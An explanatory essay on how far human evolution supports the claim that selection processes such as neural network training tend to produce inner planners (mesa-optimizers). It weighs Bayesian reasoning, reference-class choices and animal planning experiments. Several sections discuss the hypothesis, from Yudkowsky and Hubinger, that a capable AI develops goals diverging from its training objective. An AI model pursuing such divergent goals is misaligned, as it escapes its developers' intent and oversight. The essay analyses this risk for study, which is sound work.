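# How much human evolution can tell us about whether selection produces inner planners

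## The argument from human evolution and the terms it uses

People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence often use the argument from human evolution to reason about what optimization processes produce. In its simplest form, the argument is that natural selection does not plan, yet it produced humans, who do, so a process that selects hard enough for competence will tend to produce planners. Planning here means considering several possible actions, comparing their likely results and choosing the preferred one.

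The process these writers usually have in mind is neural network training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a network's numerical weights so that its outputs score better on some measure. If the argument is sound, training may produce a planning routine inside the network even though programmers do not write one into it.

An early version of the argument appears in *Optimization daemons*, an entry on Arbital, a website with explanations about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. The Alignment Forum's *Mesa-Optimization* page dates the entry to about 2016. According to the entry, natural selection "in one case pushed hard enough" that DNA came to specify a cognitive system that does its own optimization. *Optimization daemons* concludes only that heavy optimization pressure *can* turn a system into an optimizer. Later writers often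 want to conclude that it usually will, and it is hard to say how far a single case supports that stronger claim.

### Base optimizers and inner planners

Most of the current vocabulary comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They use the term "base optimizer" for the outer process, which selects systems by how well they perform. Natural selection and gradient descent are both base optimizers. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the network's error.

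A selected system is itself an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because the system is one level below the base optimizer. "Inner planner" is a plainer name for the same thing. Earlier writers used "inner optimizer" or "optimization daemon". The latter came from discussions of humans and evolution, and Hubinger and colleagues hoped to replace it, partly because it made the systems sound like people.

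*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives a bottle cap as an example of something that is not an optimizer. A cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. A designer optimized the cap earlier, by searching through possible tools for one that worked. Training similarly tunes an ordinary image classifier for low error, but the classifier generally does no optimizing of its own. If a network instead predicted the outcomes of several plans and chose the plan with the best predicted outcome, there would be two optimizers, the training algorithm and the network.

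The distinction concerns internal structure, so behaviour alone cannot establish it. Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, gave an example on the podcast AXRP (2021). OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level, looked as if it was trying to win, but Hubinger guessed that it contained a lot of heuristics and not very much search. Counting inner planners therefore requires looking inside the systems or inferring what is there, and both are hard.

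Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, questioned whether humans pass the test. He pointed out that he jumps at loud noises, follows his calendar and works out how to get dinner one step at a time, none of which looks like a search over all possible plans. Hubinger replied that searching before every movement would take far too much computation. People use heuristics much of the time, but at least sometimes they compare strategies and choose among them, and some of that search may go into revising the heuristics.

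Not everyone would agree that humans count as searchers. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* reserves "search" for processes that evaluate many candidates before returning the best. In the attached discussion, its author describes human problem-solving as "not very search-like", since a person directly evaluates perhaps a few dozen possibilities. A commenter answers that search means general problem-solving, however few candidates it examines. Humans count under the 2019 definition, which sets no minimum number of candidates. A stricter definition would weaken the argument from human evolution at its first step, before the question of frequency arises.

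Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate these terms. They write that, to a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well an organism's genes spread, including the copies in its relatives. Most of the resulting organisms, such as plants, carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance and are not trying to achieve anything. Humans have heuristics too, but their brains also run goal-directed searches, which lets them do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers.

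In a footnote, the authors say that the real situation with evolution is more complicated and that they do not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny. They offer it as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and leave the careful arguments for later in the paper. Hubinger was still cautious about the comparison in 2020, when he told the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment* podcast that evolution and machine learning run fundamentally different procedures over fundamentally different spaces. On AXRP, he called humans a "relatively non-central" example of the concept, worth thinking about because they are the only known case of such a process producing a highly intelligent system.

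The remark about plants deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the same base optimizer that produced humans also produced many organisms that do no planning. Hubinger and colleagues did not set out to estimate how often selection produces planners, and they draw no conclusion about it from plants. Anyone who does want to estimate this has to give a reason for leaving plants out.

### Existence, rate and goals

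Writers use human evolution to support three claims, often close together, but it supports some much more strongly than others. The existence claim is that selection can produce an inner planner. The rate claim is that it usually does. The goals claim is that when a planner arises, its goals will differ from what the base optimizer selected for.

If people plan and natural selection made them, then a process with no foresight can make a planner by keeping whatever performs well. This one case is enough to show that a planner does not need a designer who intends to make it. It does not show that gradient descent can do the same with the networks it trains, so the qualifier "to some extent" in the footnote is fair.

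The rate claim is at issue here. The rate is the share of cases of selection for general competence that produce an inner planner. Selection for general competence rewards success across many varied tasks or environments. The rate covers only this kind of selection because some tasks don't require a planner. For example, Hubinger and colleagues note that a short list of rules is enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly.

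For varied environments they offer a small model of why planning might pay. Suppose an environment comes in N different instances, each of which demands a completely different policy. The base optimizer has P bits of optimization power to spend, one bit being enough to cut the space of candidates in half. It can tune the system's responses directly, but that effort has to stretch over all N instances. Or it can spend some amount f(x) on building a system that does x bits of searching for itself in whatever instance it meets. Each instance then gets a total of

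(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that the base optimizer settles on the x that makes this total largest.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that P is 1,000 and each bit of search ability takes 50 bits to build. With ten instances, direct tuning gives each one 100 bits, while putting everything into search gives each one only 20. With 5,000 instances, direct tuning gives each one a fifth of a bit, while search still gives 20. With these numbers, search gives more once there are over 50 instances. Hubinger and colleagues apply the idea to evolution. They argue that plants' heuristics have to stay simple because selection is spread over so many situations, whereas an animal with a nervous system can work out a response on the spot. They also call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. For example, real instances overlap, and a heuristic that works in a thousand of them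 takes far fewer bits to tune than the model implies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state the rate claim more boldly. In the online resources to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that building AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things "will tend to cause the AIs to want things" (*Resources for Chapter 3*), and in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* they deny that humans' dogged pursuit of their desires was a fluke of selection. They make their fullest case in *The Road to Wanting*, where they argue that memorized routines generalize slowly and that a little planning helps an animal long before it reaches anything like human intelligence. Otherwise, they say, a mouse's brain would have stayed the size of a spider's.

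That argument draws on many animals, so its strength depends on which lineages should be counted. Yudkowsky and Soares also define wanting differently, by behaviour, as reliably steering the world toward certain outcomes. By this definition even a thermostat shows a very simple form of wanting, though they grant that it does not search through possible actions. Wanting in this sense could be nearly universal among competent systems even if inner planners were uncommon.

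In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a roughly 70 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a mesa-optimizer if it came within two decades and by essentially current techniques. Part of his reasoning was that research and training would mimic the way evolution produced humans who learn. When asked on AXRP how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said "I have no idea", but guessed that most networks in 2021 were not.

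The goals claim gets most of the attention, and the best-known argument from the single case of human evolution is about it. Yudkowsky (2022) makes that argument in *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect AGI to be lethal. He anticipates readers who will say that gradient descent is unlike evolution, and faults them for relying on other data points and giving little importance to "our one data point actually featuring the phenomenon in question". The passage also appears in the edited version from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

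The phenomenon is an outer optimization loop producing an inner general intelligence. Yudkowsky is discussing when behaviour diverges from what was selected for, though the phrase sounds like a remark about how often such loops produce intelligence. He argues that human behaviour stayed in line with reproductive fitness until well after farming began, then diverged quickly once people had contraception and much other technology that their ancestors lacked. He expects an AI to diverge from its training in a similar way, after it has become capable. He uses the human case the same way in the next item on the list, where he writes that humans do not explicitly pursue genetic fitness and that theirs is the only known case.

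For the goals claim, it makes sense to look only at cases in which a general intelligence arose, since the others have no goals to examine. But those cases can't show how often planners arise, because each was chosen for containing one. An estimate of the rate must also count the cases in which no general intelligence appeared, which are the ones Yudkowsky complains of. His complaint may be fair against someone arguing about goals, but it doesn't support the view that planners are common.

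When Yudkowsky touches on how often selection produces inner planners, he argues from theory. He holds that a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated cognitive machines work, and that a simple outer loop will push systems toward that structure because wrong predictions have bad consequences. This is a reason to expect a high rate, and one could accept or reject it without counting lineages.

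His critics also mostly answer him on goals. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* objects that "the human species only evolved once", whereas billions of people have each grown up and acquired values. As a rough estimate, it gives evolution 4 percent of the weight of the evidence on how inner values relate to outer criteria. That figure doesn't measure how much the human case should count as evidence of how often selection produces inner planners. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) accepts that a selected thing's goals can differ from the criterion that selected it, but accepts almost no stronger claim. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also uses humans as the famous example of diverging goals, but bases its case for expecting a mesa-optimizer at all on the advantage of planning over memorizing. *Resources for Chapter 4* shows that Yudkowsky and Soares also separate the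 two subjects, covering wanting in their third chapter and wrong wants in their fourth. The literature thus debates at length what the human case shows about goals, but contains rather little on what it shows about how often inner planners arise.

### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

Probability theory has a standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before taking the evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio connects them. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. The arithmetic is easiest in odds:

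posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that your neighbours are away on holiday, which is odds of 1 to 4. On Sunday morning, you see that their car is gone. They rarely drive on Sundays, so the chance of the car being gone is 10 percent if they are not on holiday, compared with 90 percent if they are. The likelihood ratio is therefore 9, the odds become 9 to 4, and the probability that they are on holiday rises to about 69 percent.

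Suppose you look on a Tuesday instead. The neighbours drive to work, so there is a 60 percent chance that the car is gone even if they are not on holiday. The ratio falls to 1.5, the odds become 1.5 to 4, and the probability rises only to about 27 percent. The same empty driveway is weak evidence on a Tuesday because you would probably have seen it anyway.

The same arithmetic explains why one case can settle the existence claim but leave the rate open. If selection could never produce a planner, the probability of finding human planners would be zero, so finding them rules out that hypothesis for anyone who wasn't already certain of it. Human planners are possible whether selection produces planners one time in a thousand or nine times in ten. They favour one of these rates only to the extent that they are more probable under it.

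Everything else comes from the prior, including the support from the toy model and the simple core structure. Someone who finds those arguments convincing will start and end with a high probability that planners are common, but should not attribute all of the final probability to human evolution.

To weigh the human case as evidence, one has to choose which lineages to compare with the human one, count how many times planning evolved independently among them, and estimate a rate from that count. The next step is to calculate the likelihood ratio, allowing for the fact that only beings able to reason can ask the question. One then has to give the result less weight because evolution differs from training, before combining it with the evidence from inside trained networks.

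## Choosing which lineages to count

A rate is the number of successes divided by the number of trials. The human case is one success, but the rate also depends on which other lineages count as trials. Humans could be counted among hominins, primates, mammals, animals, or species with unusually large brains. The smallest of these sets has a few dozen members, and the largest has more than a million. The chosen set is called the reference class, and the difficulty of justifying the choice is the reference class problem.

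Life insurers face the same problem. Suppose a forty-year-old who smokes and runs marathons applies for a policy. Smokers of that age die at one rate and marathon runners at another. The insurer could look only at smokers who run marathons, but it may have records of just a dozen, and if it keeps narrowing the class, it ends up with the applicant alone. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That advice doesn't help much in choosing lineages, because biologists don't have reliable statistics on planning for any of the candidate classes.

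*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) describes the general problem. We want the probability of some event, but we can classify the event in several ways, and the probability changes with the classification. Hájek argues that this is a problem for every major theory of probability, although philosophers had mostly raised it against frequentism, which defines probability as frequency within a class. If probability is the share of equally possible cases, it depends on how we divide up the cases. If it is the tendency of a type of set-up to produce a result, any actual set-up belongs to many types. Someone who thinks probabilities are only degrees of belief, but that beliefs should match known frequencies, has to say which frequencies. Permitting any consistent set of beliefs avoids the problem, but Hájek replies that such a theory no longer explains why probability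 should guide decisions.

Hájek himself proposes treating conditional probability as basic. On this view, there is no single probability that selection produces a planner, only one probability given that the lineage is a hominin one, another given that it has a large brain, and so on. He concedes that this leaves the practical question of which probability to act on. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* concludes that statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once but cannot solve it for an individual case, which is what we have with human evolution.

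### Hominins

Hominins are the species more closely related to us than to chimpanzees. Scientists have proposed over 200 names for fossil hominins, but taxonomists accept only *Homo sapiens* and 25 to 30 fossil taxa, according to Paleo Core's *Nomina*. The Smithsonian lists a more cautious 21 species, as Live Science's *How many early human species existed on Earth?* reports. These counts agree fairly closely, so the class has about 20 to 30 members.

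A species would count as a success if its members compared possible actions before choosing one. *Homo sapiens* qualifies. The evidence for the other species is indirect, because nobody can run an experiment on an extinct species and stone tools can be interpreted in more than one way.

The members of this class resemble us more than any other animals do, so comparing them holds many other things constant. But they all descend from one ancestor. If that ancestor already planned, all thirty species could have inherited the ability. Thirty successes in thirty trials would then reflect a single event that happened before the class began, and would not be evidence that selection often produces planners.

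The number of hominin species may also depend partly on how clever they were. In *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, van Holstein and Foley (2024) estimated when 17 hominin species arose and died out. In most vertebrates, if the number of existing species affects how fast new ones form, having more species slows the process. In the genus *Homo*, having more species seemed to speed it up. The evidence for this is moderate, with a 68 to 84 percent probability of a positive effect, depending on the model. Van Holstein and Foley suggest that new ways of making a living allowed *Homo* to spread repeatedly into new areas. If so, inventive lineages split into more species, and counting species gives those lineages too much weight.

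Counting genera would not help much, because the count can change without any new fossils. Towle (2026), in *Clades, Grades, and the Genus Problem*, proposes merging *Australopithecus*, *Paranthropus* and closely related genera such as *Kenyanthropus* into *Homo*, partly because *Australopithecus* as now defined excludes some of its own descendants. If other researchers agreed, the four genera named here would count as one trial instead of four.

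### Large-brained animals

A broader class might include every animal with a large brain. There is no standard count of these animals because there is no agreed threshold. If all mammals qualify, the class includes the 5,567 described species that IUCN (2016) listed and those described since. Many birds would belong too. *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses* (Hooper, Brett and Thornton, 2022) compiled published brain sizes for 1,473 bird species, but the figures for a given species often varied between datasets.

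It also matters whether a "large" brain means one that is large in absolute terms or large for the animal's body. *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) traces the long and sometimes controversial history of this question. An absolute threshold low enough to include chimpanzees would still exclude every crow. Yet *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) found that these birds did as well as great apes on a task that required them to hold back a movement.

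In this class, a species would usually count as a success if it has passed an experimental test of planning. The class includes more cases than the hominins do, and they are distantly related, so some may have evolved planning separately. Many are also still alive, so biologists can test them. The objection is that a large brain may itself be part of the outcome being counted.

### All animals

The broadest of the three classes includes all animals, so it requires no judgement about which ones are clever. As of autumn 2026, Global Names' *Catalogue of Life* page estimated that taxonomists recognize 2.3 million living species of all kinds. More than half are animals, so the class has between one and two million described members. The true number is probably much higher. In the Miami Herald, the biologist John Wiens put known species of all kinds at about 2.5 million and said the real total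 might be in the tens or hundreds of millions, or even the low billions.

A success means the same thing as before, but a failure is much harder to establish because almost nobody has tested these animals for planning. Healy (2022), in *Adding the neuro to cognition*, notes that researchers have given little attention to problem-solving in invertebrates, which make up most of the animal kingdom. A count of one or two million trials therefore consists mostly of lineages nobody has examined, and treating each of them as a failure lowers the rate without evidence.

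Many of these lineages also never faced selection for general competence. Tapeworms, for example, live in guts where food arrives already digested, so they provide no evidence about how often such selection produces planners.

This count also doesn't match the hominin one, because the species catalogues cover living species, while nearly all hominins are extinct. Counting only living species in both classes would leave the hominin class with one member and a success rate of 100 percent. If extinct species were included in both, the number of animal species would grow enormously, and hardly any of the added species would have left evidence of how they behaved.

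Choosing animals also means leaving out plants. This is fair if the aim is a close comparison with training a neural network, provided the resulting rate is said to apply only to lineages with neurons. Developers give a network its adjustable weights before training starts, so the closest biological comparison is a lineage that already had neurons when the selection in question began. Plants' lack of a nervous system is a weaker reason on its own. In the toy model from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, selection determines how much is invested in machinery for search, so a lineage that never grew a nervous system is one of the possible results, and leaving it out removes a case where selection failed to produce a planner.

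The same defense is weaker for the large-brained class. Developers also choose a network's size in advance, but nobody chose the size of an animal's brain. Brains use a lot of energy, so a lineage keeps a large one only if its benefits make up for that, and planning is one possible benefit. Unlike a large untrained network, a large brain may therefore be a sign that planning has already evolved.

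### Why choosing by brain size is circular

Estimating the rate requires knowing which lineages faced selection for general competence, and nobody can observe this directly. Inferring it from a big brain or clever behaviour would make planners more likely to be counted than non-planners, if planners are more likely than other animals to have those traits.

The size of the resulting error follows from the odds formula used for the empty driveway. Among lineages that really did face selection for general competence,

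odds of planning inside the class = true odds × (chance that a planner passes the entry test ÷ chance that a non-planner passes it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 lineages faced such selection and 40 of them evolved planning, so the true rate is 4 percent. Suppose also that 90 percent of the planners have large brains, but only 5 percent of the non-planners do. If we count only large-brained lineages, we get 36 planners and 48 non-planners, a rate of about 43 percent, which is more than ten times too high. If we instead count only lineages that solve unfamiliar problems, planners might be 200 times as likely to be counted as non-planners, and the rate would be about 89 percent. If we count only lineages that plan, the rate is 100 percent by definition.

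This could easily happen with the genus *Homo*. According to Towle, brain size was often a primary defining feature of the genus, and many researchers opposed admitting *Homo habilis* largely because its brain was too small. Anyone who used *Homo* as a reference class then would have been counting species that taxonomists had chosen partly for their large brains. The genus now includes *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*, whose brains were about the size of an australopith's or only slightly larger.

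The severity of the bias depends on how closely brain size tracks planning ability, and the evidence on that is mixed. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes the best-known comparison, in which MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In one, the animal had to look for food in a new place after repeatedly finding it in an old one. In the other, it had to reach around a transparent cylinder to get the food inside instead of reaching straight for it. Absolute brain volume best predicted success. But both tasks measure self-control, which planning may require but which is not the same as planning. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds* adds that on the first task, the link with brain size held only among monkeys and apes.

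Healy calls whole-brain size at best a very crude measure of cognition. Much of the brain handles things like hormones and movement, and some of the data still come from filling skulls with lead shot. Work in her field also shows that a part of the brain can grow for a narrow purpose. Birds that hide food tend to have a larger hippocampus, which matters for spatial memory. Among tits, the species that hide food remembered locations for longer, but did not remember more of them. Choosing lineages by brain size can therefore include some that were selected for one particular task and leave out others that were selected for many.

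This bias would vanish if selection for general competence enlarged brains equally whether or not it also produced planning, because the two chances in the formula would then be equal. That is possible, since a big brain could hold many heuristics, but nobody has shown it. Until someone does, a high rate of planning among large-brained animals is weak evidence of how often selection produces planners.

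### Criteria to fix before the count

The solution is to choose lineages by the conditions they faced rather than by how they responded. A variable habitat, a broad diet, a long life and complex social groups seem like reasonable conditions to use, because each gives an animal a wider range of problems to solve. Biologists can measure all four, but every measure has weaknesses.

Hooper and colleagues compare two measures of habitat variability. One is temperature variation, and the other combines seasonal change, the length of snow cover and differences between years. In a study of crows and related birds, temperature variation showed no link with brain size across 59 species, but the combined measure did show a link across 46. The smaller sample may explain some of this difference, but a habitat can count as variable on one measure and not on another.

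A deeper difficulty is that biologists must usually infer past conditions from present ones, which *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* lists as a major drawback of comparative work. Humans now live in nearly every climate, largely because they can invent clothes, shelters and tools. If we choose lineages by their range today, we are partly choosing them for the planning ability we are studying. The relevant range is the one our ancestors occupied before they could plan, and for most lineages the equivalent is hard to reconstruct.

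To measure diet breadth, Hooper and colleagues use an index based on how much of an animal's diet comes from each of seven types of food, including seeds, fruit, nectar and invertebrates. The index is roughly the average difference between two items drawn at random from the diet, so a bird that eats only seeds scores zero, even if it eats fifty kinds and each takes a different technique to open. Diet records are also often incomplete. *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots* says that biologists have only fragmentary knowledge of the feeding habits of the species it tested. The records for extinct animals are worse. For decades *Paranthropus*, a hominin with massive teeth, appeared to specialize in hard foods, but Towle cites growing evidence that neither its eastern nor its southern populations ate much of them.

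Long life is simpler to define, either as the longest recorded lifespan of a species or as the usual age at which its members first reproduce. The first figure favours animals that zoos have kept in large numbers. Neither measures how varied a life has been. Some clams live for centuries on the seabed, and an oak meets both this criterion and the habitat one. Planning may also lengthen life by helping animals avoid danger, so the measurement should again come from before planning evolved.

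Social complexity is the hardest of the four to define. Group size is easy to record, and Hooper and colleagues separate birds that forage alone, in pairs, in groups of under 30 or in larger groups. But it may be the wrong measure. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* notes that among monkeys and apes larger groups go with a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, while among birds brain size is linked to long-term pairs. Using what animals do in their groups instead can bring back the circularity. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, a review of 44 studies of primate brains, groups deception and coalitions with measures of cognition. An animal that deceives a rival may well be planning, so deception should not be a criterion for including its lineage in the class.

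Borrowing these criteria from research on brain evolution carries another risk. Hooper and colleagues chose their ecological and social variables because earlier studies had linked them to brain size, which made sense for testing how stable such links are. But someone who adopts a criterion because it goes with large brains is indirectly choosing lineages by brain size. Diet breadth should be included because an animal that eats many kinds of food faces many kinds of problems, and it would still belong on the list if animals with broad diets turned out to have small brains.

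Researchers also have to set thresholds and decide how to combine the criteria, for example by requiring a lineage to pass all four or any three. There is no correct answer, but they can write the rule down before looking at the evidence on planning and have someone who has not seen that evidence apply it.

### Signs of a badly chosen class

Readers should be suspicious of any change to the class of lineages made after the count. Most octopuses live for only a year or two and spend most of that time alone, so a rule that required long life and complex groups would exclude them. An analyst who then dropped the lifespan requirement because octopuses seem clever would be choosing the class to fit the outcome. Excluding a lineage because it had failed a planning test would be the same mistake.

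Some revisions to a reference class are legitimate. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* gives the example of forecasting deaths in the next war from the record of all past wars. If modern wars differ from older ones, the forecaster can switch to a more representative class. The reason for the switch is a fact about warfare, and it would justify the switch whether that raised or lowered the forecast. Revisions to the lineage count should meet the same standard. An analyst who learns that a species lived in a stable habitat after all should remove it from the class whether or not it plans.

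The other warning sign is an estimate that jumps when the boundary moves a little. Suppose humans are the only planners among IUCN's 5,567 mammal species. If "large-brained" means above the median for brain size relative to body size, about 2,800 species qualify. If it means the top 0.5 percent, about 28 do. Both are ordinary uses of the phrase, but the second gives a rate a hundred times the first, so the estimate depends mostly on the definition chosen. Any other planners among the mammals would narrow the gap to some extent, which is one reason to count independent origins before estimating a rate.

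It is best to report the estimate for several classes, chosen before doing the arithmetic. A sensible set would include hominins, all animals with nervous systems, and the lineages that pass the four criteria. It could also include large-brained animals, with a warning that their rate is probably too high. For each class, the report should give the entry rule, the number of members, the number tested, and the number of independent successes. It should also list each class's rate separately, because averaging them would hide the disagreement between classes.

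## Counting how often planning evolved

To count the planners in any of these classes, biologists need a test that an animal can pass or fail. An inner planner, by definition, searches through possible actions, but biologists can't watch a raven do this or ask it to describe what it did. Most experiments therefore test whether the animal acts now to prepare for a situation it will meet later, which is easier to observe.

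Preparing and searching can each occur without the other. A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn prepares for winter, but it may be following an inherited routine without comparing options. A monkey that considers two branches before jumping may be searching, even if it never prepares for tomorrow. So passing a test of preparation is good evidence of search only if the animal couldn't have passed by simpler means, and an animal that fails may still search in other situations.

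Researchers try to design tests that rule out the simpler explanations. They may let an animal eat its fill before giving it food to store, so that present hunger can't explain the storing. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can act for a need they do not currently feel. Researchers may also use a task that the species never meets in the wild, where an inherited routine is unlikely to help. They may examine the first trial separately, because the animal has not yet had a chance to learn how the test works.

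### Tests on apes, jays, ravens and rats

In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Mulcahy and Call tested bonobos and orangutans. According to Scientific American, they trained five of each to get fruit out of an apparatus with a tool. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose between the right tool and useless objects. The ape went to a waiting room, and the researchers cleared away whatever it had left behind. When it came back an hour later, it could get the fruit only if it had taken the right tool. The apes did this more often than the baseline rate. The result held in further experiments when the delay was 14 hours and when the apes chose without seeing the apparatus.

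Mulcahy and Call checked whether the apes were carrying the tool just out of habit by testing four apes that had no use for it when they returned. Two never brought it and the other two seldom did, according to Science News' *Mental Leap*.

The best-known test on birds used western scrub-jays, which hide food and come back for it. *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, describes how eight jays learned that they would get breakfast in one of two rooms but not in the other. During this period they got only powdered food, which they couldn't hide, so they couldn't learn from rewards where to hide food. One evening the researchers unexpectedly gave them whole pieces of food. Although the jays had eaten their fill, they hid an average of about 16 pieces in the room without breakfast and about 5 in the other. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in fifty.

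Eight birds is a small sample, and jays specialize in hiding food. They may have an inborn tendency to hide it where they have gone hungry, which would give the same result without any search. The result also did not replicate in Canada jays, as Veit, Browning and colleagues (2025) note in *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (corvids are the family that includes jays, crows and ravens).

In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) avoided the problem of specialization by giving five hand-raised ravens two tasks that wild ravens do not perform. The ravens learned to open an apparatus containing food with a stone, and to exchange a token for food with a person. Each raven then saw the apparatus, or the person asking for the token, when it had no stone or token. An hour later, in a different place, it chose between the useful object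 and three useless ones, and then had to wait 15 minutes before it could use its choice.

The ravens chose and used the stone in 11 of 14 trials on average. They picked the token 143 times out of 144, though they later exchanged only 78 percent of the tokens. With a 17-hour delay, they succeeded in 89 percent of trials with the stone and 96 percent with the token. Three ravens did both tasks and two did one each, and the birds chose the useful object in all eight first trials.

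Kabadayi and Osvath then added a small piece of food to the tray. The ravens always took it when the tray held no tool or token. When the tray held one, they chose the object over the food in about 73 percent of trials to get a better reward 15 minutes later. That rose to 100 percent when they could use the object immediately. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that a bird that valued the stone only for itself would have taken it equally often, however long the wait.

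These three experiments infer planning from behaviour. *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (Pfeiffer and Foster, 2013) instead reports recordings from inside the brains of four rats. The rats looked for liquid chocolate in a square arena two metres wide with 36 food wells. They alternated between searching for chocolate at an unpredictable well and returning to a home well, which the researchers moved each day. Electrodes recorded up to 250 neurons at once in the hippocampus, where many cells fire mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. Pfeiffer and Foster could work out from the firing pattern which place the cells represented at any moment.

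When a rat stood still, its cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path across the arena in about a tenth of a second. If the rat was away from the home well, the path tended to lead from the rat to the well. The path also matched the rat's next route better than its previous one, including during the first 19 trials of each day, when every trip home was a new combination of start and goal. Pfeiffer and Foster compared the 2,028 sequences with shuffled versions of the same recordings and found that each was unlikely to have occurred by chance.

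This comes closer to the definition than any choice of tools does, because the brain represents an action before the animal takes it. But an animal could represent one route without comparing several, and Pfeiffer and Foster say it remains unknown whether the sequences can be used to find the best path around barriers. *The content of hippocampal “replay”* reviews an earlier experiment in which rats chose between two arms of a maze they had learned well. Just before they chose, their sequences were more likely to represent the correct path than the incorrect one. If some sequences represented each path, the rats may have been comparing the two paths, though the recordings cannot show that the sequences determined the choice.

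### Could the animals have learned without planning?

The main rival explanation is associative learning, in which an animal comes to value actions and objects that have led to rewards. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, built a computer model of such learning and ran it through the ape and raven experiments. The model stores two kinds of value. One, v, is the value of performing a behaviour B on meeting a stimulus S. The other, w, is the value of the stimulus itself. After the animal does B and meets the next stimulus, S′, both values change:

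change in v(S→B) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

change in w(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here u is the inborn value of a stimulus, which is high for food and zero for a stone. The learning rate α sets how much each experience changes the learned values. Lind set α to 0.2 and u to 6 for the good food.

The second equation allows value to spread backwards from the food. Suppose all the w values start at zero and we ignore the small penalty Lind assigned to each action. The first time a raven gets food from the apparatus, the apparatus's value rises from 0 to 1.2, a fifth of the way to 6. The second time, it rises to 2.16. By then, reaching the apparatus works as a kind of reward, so the value of picking up the stone that gets the bird there rises too. With enough training, the stone becomes worth almost as much as the food.

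The model then chooses each behaviour with a probability proportional to e^v, where v is the behaviour's value. If taking the stone has a value of 3 and taking each of three useless objects has a value of zero, it picks the stone about 87 percent of the time. It takes the stone because stones have become valuable, and it never represents the apparatus returning in 15 minutes.

Lind simulated 500 animals for each experiment, using the same settings every time. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, as the real ones had, because the ravens had more training and had already learned that the other objects were useless. The simulated ravens also did worse when they had to wait beside a small reward, and almost perfectly without the wait. Lind attributes this improvement to every correct choice leading directly to food, which strengthened the learned values faster. This greatly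 weakens Kabadayi and Osvath's argument from the delay. Their argument from first trials is also weaker, because the ravens had made 35 rewarded exchanges with the token before the first test.

A simpler version of the model, without the w values, failed. It came to prefer the small reward because the stone and token never gained value of their own. Critics of associative explanations are therefore right that the most basic kind of associative learning cannot account for the results, but those who reject associative learning on that ground have tested only its weakest form.

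The full model has gaps too. It underestimated how well the ravens did with the stone, and it fitted worst for the apes that had no use for the tool. Lind says a larger penalty for carrying the tool would improve that fit, and the longer delay between picking it up and getting a reward may have confused the apes. The model also does not cover jays hiding food. Lind concludes only that nobody can rule out associative learning in the ape and raven experiments, which is fair for a model that reproduces the results of two studies.

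Lind finds it odd that biologists play down associative learning when AI researchers have used it to beat people at Go and chess. This comparison partly undercuts Lind's conclusion, because the Go program in the paper Lind cites also relied on tree search, which examines possible sequences of moves before choosing one. The program used the values it had learned to guide that search.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "planning". Lind reports that Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about a future that the animal cannot currently sense, in an area where it has no inborn predisposition. Lind's model meets this definition, but it would not qualify as an inner planner because it cannot simulate or compare outcomes. An experiment could therefore show that ravens plan by Osvath and Kabadayi's definition without showing that they are inner planners, so it would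 not add to the count.

Some researchers who study apes accept that training can explain part of their results. In the 2013 study *Great apes can defer exchange*, chimpanzees and orangutans saved an object to trade for food later. The paper says the apes may have chosen the object because they had been rewarded for it so heavily in training.

In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) designed a stricter test in response to this kind of objection. The team included people who had interpreted earlier animal studies in opposite ways, and they registered the method in advance. They were also responding to a study in which children under five remembered which problem they had seen but chose at random between two attractive objects, only one of which would solve it. A child can therefore pass the usual test, which offers only one attractive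 object, by picking that object.

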